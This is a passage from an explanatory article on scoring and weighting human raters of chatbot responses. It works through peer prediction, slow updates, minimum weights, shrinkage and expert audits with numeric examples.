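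That expectation fails for a rater who notices an error that others miss. In the five-rater example, suppose A is the correct response in a disputed pair, B is the popular mistake, and everyone ranks C between them. A correct rater has one correct colleague and three mistaken ones, so among those colleagues A beats C a quarter of the time and B beats C three quarters of the time. The correct rater therefore scores -0.5 on average for an honest label and 0.5 for a false one. A mistaken rater has two colleagues on each side and scores 0 on average. On these items, the mechanism ranks mistaken raters above correct ones and rewards the correct ones for lying.

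Peer prediction also has uninformative equilibria, in which nobody evaluates the responses and nobody gains by being the first to do so. If raters earned points only for matching each other, they could all choose the first response on the screen and earn the full score. Under the *Carrot and Stick* formula, this strategy earns nothing on average if developers shuffle the order, because the two terms cancel. But raters can still coordinate on a visible feature such as length. If A is the longest response, C the next and B the shortest, a rater who chooses A earns 1 every time, more than the 0.23 for honest but noisy judgement.

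*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) states this limitation. Each rater ranks a set of items, and the mechanism scores two rankings by the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently. Two rankings of four items that disagree about one of the six pairs score (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The paper shows that if raters cannot coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, the mechanism is "strongly truthful", meaning that honest reporting earns a higher score than other equilibria. In tests on simulated rankings and on people's rankings of sushi, the score remained sensitive to the quality of the reports. For chatbot responses, however, length is an outside ordering that every rater can see, and raters who prefer long answers can follow it without agreeing to.

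The main expense of peer prediction is having more than one rater judge the same response. This costs less than expert labels, but it adds no outside information about which response is right.

### Slow updates and minimum weights

When a score may be wrong, developers can reduce the damage by limiting how fast or how far it changes a rater's weight. TriTrust-PBRL, for example, includes an optional cap on how much the trust placed in a rater can change in one step.

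Slow updates delay lock-in but don't prevent it. In the five-rater example, scoring raters against the majority verdict with α at 0.5 reduces the correct pair's share of the weight from 40% to 19% in ten updates. With α at 0.05, the same fall takes about 105 updates. But scoring against true outcomes also takes longer to correct the majority, which, from equal weights, becomes correct after 41 updates instead of four.

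A minimum weight limits how far a correct rater's weight can fall. If no rater can drop below half of the largest weight, the two correct raters keep at least 25% of the total. The majority is still wrong, but correcting it takes fewer updates. After 20 mistaken updates without a minimum, it would take 24 updates against true outcomes to make the majority correct. With the minimum, it takes 11, however long the mistaken scoring went on. The drawback is that a rater who clicks at random also keeps half of a good rater's influence.

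A gentler limit pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Raj's *PEBS* does this when correcting for how raters use a rating scale. It fits a separate correction for each rater on held-out ratings, then moves it towards the average correction. On PRISM's ratings of chatbot responses, this reduced prediction error by 8.58% compared with using one slope for everyone.

The same idea applies to test questions. Suppose raters' accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A rater who gets 60% of 20 questions right then has an estimated accuracy of about 69%. Adjusting scores toward the average protects raters who were unlucky on a short test. It does little for a rater with thousands of labels who disagrees with a mistaken model, because the average barely changes an estimate based on that many labels.

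A rater with a low score can recover only if they still receive work. Chen and colleagues studied a system that chooses which rater to ask about which pair. When it chose without considering what it would learn about the raters, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because it gave too many pairs to bad raters. They therefore had the system use some questions to test raters, on pairs whose answers it was already confident about. This test still depends on the system's own errors, since a confident mistake would count against raters who answered that pair correctly. Chen and colleagues also mention sometimes choosing a rater and pair at random, which would keep low-scoring raters in the data for someone to audit.

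### Auditing the five raters

In an audit, an expert labels some items and developers score the raters against those labels. Even if developers knew each rater's accuracy perfectly, weighting raters by accuracy might not correct the majority's mistakes. In the example, the two correct raters are right on 100% of the items and the other three on 80%. With weights proportional to accuracy, the two correct raters have a combined weight of 2 and the other three have 2.4, so the mistaken answer still wins. Repeated updates can correct it because they compound the difference between the raters' weights.

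Developers who normally score raters against the weighted majority can replace some of these updates with audits. While the majority is wrong, each ordinary update with α at 0.5 multiplies the correct raters' weights by 0.9, and each audit of a random sample multiplies the other raters' weights by 0.9. One audit therefore cancels one ordinary update, so more than half of all updates must be audits for the correct raters to gain weight relative to the others. Once there have been four more audits than ordinary updates, the majority becomes correct. Ordinary updates then favour the correct raters too, and developers can stop the audits.

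Developers can manage with fewer audits if each audit has more effect. The table assumes that audits come at regular intervals, starting from equal weights, with the ordinary updates first:

| α for ordinary updates | α for audits | Items in the audit | Audits needed to reverse the direction | Updates until the majority is right, with every third one an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Random | More than one update in two | Never |
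| 0.5 | 1 | Random | One in three | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Disputed only | One in seven | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Random | One in eleven | 15 |

The last row shows that slow updates help by reducing the effect of each ordinary score, so occasional trusted labels can outweigh many self-referential ones.

Audits also have more effect early on. A single audit of disputed items at the start halves the three mistaken raters' combined weight from 3 to 1.5, below the correct pair's 2, and the weighted majority is right from then on. After ten unaudited updates, the same correction takes three audits.

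These figures assume that each audit reflects the raters' true error rates. A random audit of five items has a 33% chance of including no disputed items, in which case it changes nothing. The developer can find disputed items more efficiently by checking labels on which a low-weight rater disagrees with the model. In the example, the correct raters are right in every such case. If the model is right 80% of the time, a rater who clicks at random would be right in only 20% of such cases. Ten checks are enough to tell them apart, since the random clicker has less than a 1% chance of being right six or more times.

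Audits also affect what raters choose to report. The rater in the earlier example is 90% sure that A is better but thinks the model has only a 30% chance of favouring it. If one update in ten is an audit and all updates count equally, this rater best protects their weight by reporting 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. If audits count ten times as much, the best report rises to about 0.62, which at least favours A, as the rater does. This works only if raters know about the audits and cannot tell which items they cover.

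Checking disagreements cannot find a mistake that every rater and the model share, because it produces no disagreements. To find such a mistake, the expert also has to label a random sample of all items, including ones on which everyone agrees. If a shared mistake affects 5% of all items, the expert needs to check 59 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
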